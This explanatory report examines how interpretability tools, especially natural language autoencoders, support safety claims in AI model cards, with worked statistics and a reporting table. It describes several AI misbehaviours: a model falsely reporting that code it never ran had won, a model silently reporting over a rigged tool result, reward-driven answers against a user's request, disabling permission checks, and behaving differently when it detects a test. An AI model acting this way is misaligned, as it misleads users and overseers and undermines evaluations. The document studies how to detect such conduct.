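The tool was a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had introduced in May. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces

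error = average of |h − ĥ|²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. A person or model has to label an SAE latent, but an NLA writes a new description for every activation. Someone still has to decide what the descriptions amount to.

For Mythos 5.1, an investigator program built on Claude read transcripts and the NLA text, looking for places where the internals differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. In one pattern, the internals seemed to refer to an imagined hidden grader, and in another they seemed to mark something the model had written as made up. For example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version had won "decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The NLA text at those words included "never actually ran it in the session".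 Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

The transcript is enough to show that the report of the runs was false, but only the NLA text supports the claim that the model represented it as false.

The analysis covered only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. It can therefore help explain suspicious behaviour, but it can't show that unflagged transcripts are clean or that the released model works the same way inside. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate, no comparison transcripts and no measure of agreement between the human reviewers. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude had produced it. The difference was only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, but it is a reason to add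 an investigator that isn't Claude.

The company also relied on about 4,100 automated investigations of the model's behaviour and on monitoring of the model's internal use. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Other cards contain similar claims. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that they are transgressive. Anthropic had also studied what it called "transgressive action" features in the earlier Mythos Preview. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's judgments about risk categories are ultimately "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. He wants to know what result would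 have changed the decision. Readers could ask the same about the NLA findings, since outsiders can't tell what would have counted as a significant concern.

### How far to believe the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These rules of thumb come from claims that anyone can check against the text, but the safety findings depend on claims about what the model believes or intends, which nobody can check that way.

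Reconstructing an activation well isn't enough to validate a description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes how well a description rebuilds an activation from whether the model itself is sensitive to what the description claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested for a related weakness by having a model score the true description of an activation against rival descriptions. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the rivals were fluent versions of the same description with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons, where chance is 50 percent. A description can therefore clearly match the right activation and still contain a false claim that has little effect on the score.

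In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that standard NLA training improved predictions of the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details to the descriptions. Their alternative training method kept the improvement and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

### Why a lead needs less support than an all-clear

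A doubtful reading can still be a good lead. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the NLA text suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, even before the message mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they later found examples. If the NLA had been wrong, they would have lost some time. Their conclusion now rests largely on the training data, which anyone with access can read.

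An explanation of a known incident needs more support, because a company that gets it wrong may fix the wrong thing. In another test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text referred to deception, but only at the point where the model reported its answer, so the team inferred that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate causal method supported the view that the model had worked out 491 in advance. That helps confirm where the number came from, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

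The claim that a dangerous tendency is absent needs the most evidence. If a tool finds nothing, the tendency may be absent, the tool may be unable to detect it, or the test may never have triggered it. Researchers therefore have to show that the tool would probably have found the tendency if it were present, for instance by testing the tool on models with a planted tendency. In *AuditBench*, tools that read a model's internals often did little to help an agent find planted behaviours, so finding nothing with such tools is weak evidence of absence.

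### Competing ideas of a good standard

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could do more than ordinary behavioural tests if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim comes with a stated result that would refute it, which makes it useful for finding and fixing the cause of a fault. A reproducible claim holds across runs and on different data, so it can expose bad reasoning behind a plausible answer. A predictive claim identifies inputs the model is likely to fail on before anyone has seen it do so.

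A hypothetical translation model illustrates the need to test claims on different data. To translate "the doctor" into Spanish, the model must choose a gender, and it chooses the masculine. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron determines the choice. "Responds to doctors" and "responds to men" then fit the neuron equally well, though only the first suggests that the model infers gender from a profession. A sentence about a man who isn't a doctor would distinguish between these explanations. In a real case, researchers found a "refusal" feature on chat conversations, but it failed to carry over when the model read ordinary web text.

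These properties are necessary, but an incomplete account can still be falsifiable and reproducible, as the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication were.

Sharkey and colleagues emphasize validating hypotheses. They warn that without validation, studies leave a lot of room for subjective interpretation and offer no objective way to choose between explanations. Lan and colleagues agree, but doubt that researchers can do all the necessary checking in individual papers. They propose a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, small criticisms and partial results at any time. Users would also debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence accumulates. Another tool would record what each claim depends on and warn people who follow the claim if an assumption fails. Such a tool could have warned researchers who built on the matrix account that its multiplication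 step was in doubt.

Lan and colleagues use an invented audit to show why details matter. In it, researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to mark a patient's description as urgent. They copy activations from a description with heart attack symptoms into the model's run on a description without those symptoms. The auditors check the data, reproduce the plots and find no problem until they see that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent."

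Some made-up figures show the problem. Suppose that copying in one component raises the probability of "urgent" from 10 to 20 percent and of "not urgent" from 10 to 40 percent. The published measure has doubled. But the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers is

log( P(urgent) / P(not urgent) )

which falls from log(0.10 / 0.10) = 0 to log(0.20 / 0.40) = −0.69. The component actually pushes the model towards "not urgent", and a hospital that relied on it could make the model worse.

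The same example supports the objection that checklists give false assurance, because the study passes seven steps before it fails and would have passed a shorter list. Lan and colleagues accept that passing an audit doesn't prove a study right, and want guidelines to be only one part of a wider judgment. That is sensible for researchers, but it may not work for a busy official who needs a yes or no, especially one who hears only that the study passed the audit.

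Others object that the field is too young for standards and that setting them now could discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal, open to revision, and tried out before anyone trusts them. But a release decision needs a fixed version of the rules, so developers could apply a dated version to safety claims and exempt exploratory work.

The platform also needs volunteers, whom Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited, and access to the models being studied. Anthropic released trained NLAs for open models, but outsiders can't repeat its analysis of Mythos 5.1 without that model's activations. MechEvalAgent, which reruns a study's code, would have the same problem.

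In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers start from a concrete safety goal, pick a measurable task that stands in for it, and judge a method by whether it beats simpler ones on that task. The advantage is that a convincing story doesn't count in a method's favor unless it improves the result. The approach differs from what Lee and colleagues want, because a method could do well without anyone understanding the mechanism.

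The main worry is that a proxy can stop tracking the goal. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained 12 NLAs on an open-weight model and tested them throughout training on tasks with a standard to check against. Every score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book excerpt was written and which technique the model might have used on a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may drop information that matters to an auditor but contributes little to reconstruction.

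They found the decline because they had several tasks, so their result is stronger evidence against relying on one proxy than against the pragmatic approach. But tasks can become outdated as models improve. Their test of hidden knowledge works only if the model can't reliably report the fact when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, could often work out the answers from the text, which leaves little for an NLA to add. And for a tendency that nobody has observed, such as long-term deception by a frontier model, researchers have to build the task themselves and hope it resembles the real tendency.

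### Testing a claim that a feature detects tests

Suppose a company claims "this feature is active when the model recognises a test". The claim would be important because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety evaluation. It combines four separate claims, about what the feature represents, how often it is active when it shouldn't be, how often it is inactive when it should be active, and how it affects the model's behaviour.

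The label is the hardest to check because nobody can observe the model's belief. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that classifiers trained to detect when a model recognizes it is being evaluated may respond to the layout of benchmark questions instead. It studied only one model with 8 billion parameters and one simple type of classifier, but the problem could easily affect others because benchmarks tend to look alike.

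Researchers can check whether a feature responds to tests or to benchmark layout by varying the two separately. For example, the feature might be active on 90 percent of tests written like benchmarks, 85 percent of real requests written like benchmarks, 15 percent of tests disguised as ordinary requests and 10 percent of ordinary requests. Changing the layout then changes the activation rate by 75 percentage points, while changing whether the request is a test changes it by only 5, so "benchmark layout" would be a much better label.

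Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with the missing ground truth by making the model more or less likely to think it was being tested. They compared evaluations with real use, rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, and altered the activations directly. Each time, the share of transcripts in which NLA text mentioned a test changed as they had predicted, even when the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. This is good evidence that the NLA picks up something related to tests, but it is not yet enough to show that the model believes it is being tested. Making a prompt more realistic also changes its text, and when researchers add a direction to the activations, the NLA may simply describe that direction.

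Measuring false alarms requires a large sample of ordinary use. The team took 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if a grading model found a mention of testing in the NLA description of any of them. Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 percent. This shows that the grading model grades descriptions much as people do, but not that the descriptions are right about the model they describe.

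Using 50 tokens also gives the method 50 chances of a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1 percent chance of causing one, the method would flag 39 percent of ordinary transcripts. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, so the rate per token must have been far lower on that material. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and a feature that responds to the topic of testing would also flag them. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 50 runs from about 1 to 13 percent, so the sample is too small to give a precise false alarm rate per transcript.

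Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the NLA research, reports that the method detected recognition of a test on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark and on less than 1 percent of real conversations. If a company scanned 10,000 conversations, 100 of them tests, with that 26 percent detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the method would correctly flag 26 tests and wrongly flag 99 real conversations. Only about one flag in five would come from a test. This is acceptable if a person reads the flagged conversations, but not if each flag counts as proof.

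Misses are harder to count. The method flagged 26 percent of the problems, but the model may not have recognised the rest as tests, so they can't all be counted as misses. Researchers need cases where they have some other reason to think the model recognised a test. They could collect transcripts in which the model eventually writes that it suspects a test, then check whether the feature was active beforehand. The model may write this only in obvious cases, so researchers should also train a model to recognise a secret sign of testing without mentioning it. Lan and colleagues recommend checking for misses in this way because another feature may take over some of the cases, as happened with the "sta" latent and "state".

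To test the feature's causal role, researchers can suppress it during tests and see whether the model behaves worse. They should compare this with suppressing a random direction by the same amount, and check that unrelated abilities remain intact. These checks are needed because, according to Lee and colleagues, changing one feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as changing a different feature. If suppressing the feature has no effect, the model may still use the information through other features.

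An experiment on a related concept shows that such tests can work. Under a hidden instruction that even numbers earned a reward, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a change in a random direction had less effect.

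A model can recognise a test without acting on it. Bazzani and Mossing asked whether NLA text could reveal if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither better NLAs nor longer training improved the result beyond the early stage. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. To learn whether a model would behave differently outside a test, a company probably has to change the conditions and observe what the model does.

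### What a clean run of tests can rule out

Suppose that a team finds no failures in n independent tests. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rates that would produce a clean run at least 5 percent of the time extend up to roughly

p = 3 / n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be near 10 percent after 30 clean tests, meaning tests with no failures, and near 1 percent after 300. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety controls or disabled permission checks, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Ruling out a rate above 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 clean tests.

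The rule assumes that the tests detect every failure. If the detector catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes

p = 3 / (n × s)

so 300 clean tests with a detector that catches half of all failures leave room for a rate of 2 percent. If nobody knows s, nobody can calculate the limit. Three hundred rewordings of ten scenarios also provide much less evidence than 300 separate scenarios.

Above all, the limit applies only to cases like those tested. Tests on short English conversations give a company little evidence about how an agent will behave when it works alone for days. If the model can recognise tests, it may behave differently in every test than in real use, however many tests the company runs.

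### A reporting table

The table below is this report's own synthesis, not a published standard. The example is invented, and its prediction is wrong on one of two points.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact claim and the decision it supports | The feature is active when the model recognises a test; the company will use it to choose transcripts for people to read |
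| Who judged | How many people or models, and their stake in the result | Two outside raters checked that the disguised tests looked like real requests |
| What was hidden | Facts that could have steered the judges | Which items were tests, and the feature's activations |
| Comparison case | Where the finding should be absent | Real requests in benchmark layout, and a random direction |
| Prediction | The pass mark, and when the team recorded it | Registered beforehand: active on at least 80% of 300 disguised tests and at most 2% of 300 real requests |
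| Result | Every outcome, including failures | 84% of tests (pass) and 5% of real requests (fail) |
| Scope | The models and inputs covered, and what remains untested | Coding tasks in English on one model version; no test of causal role |
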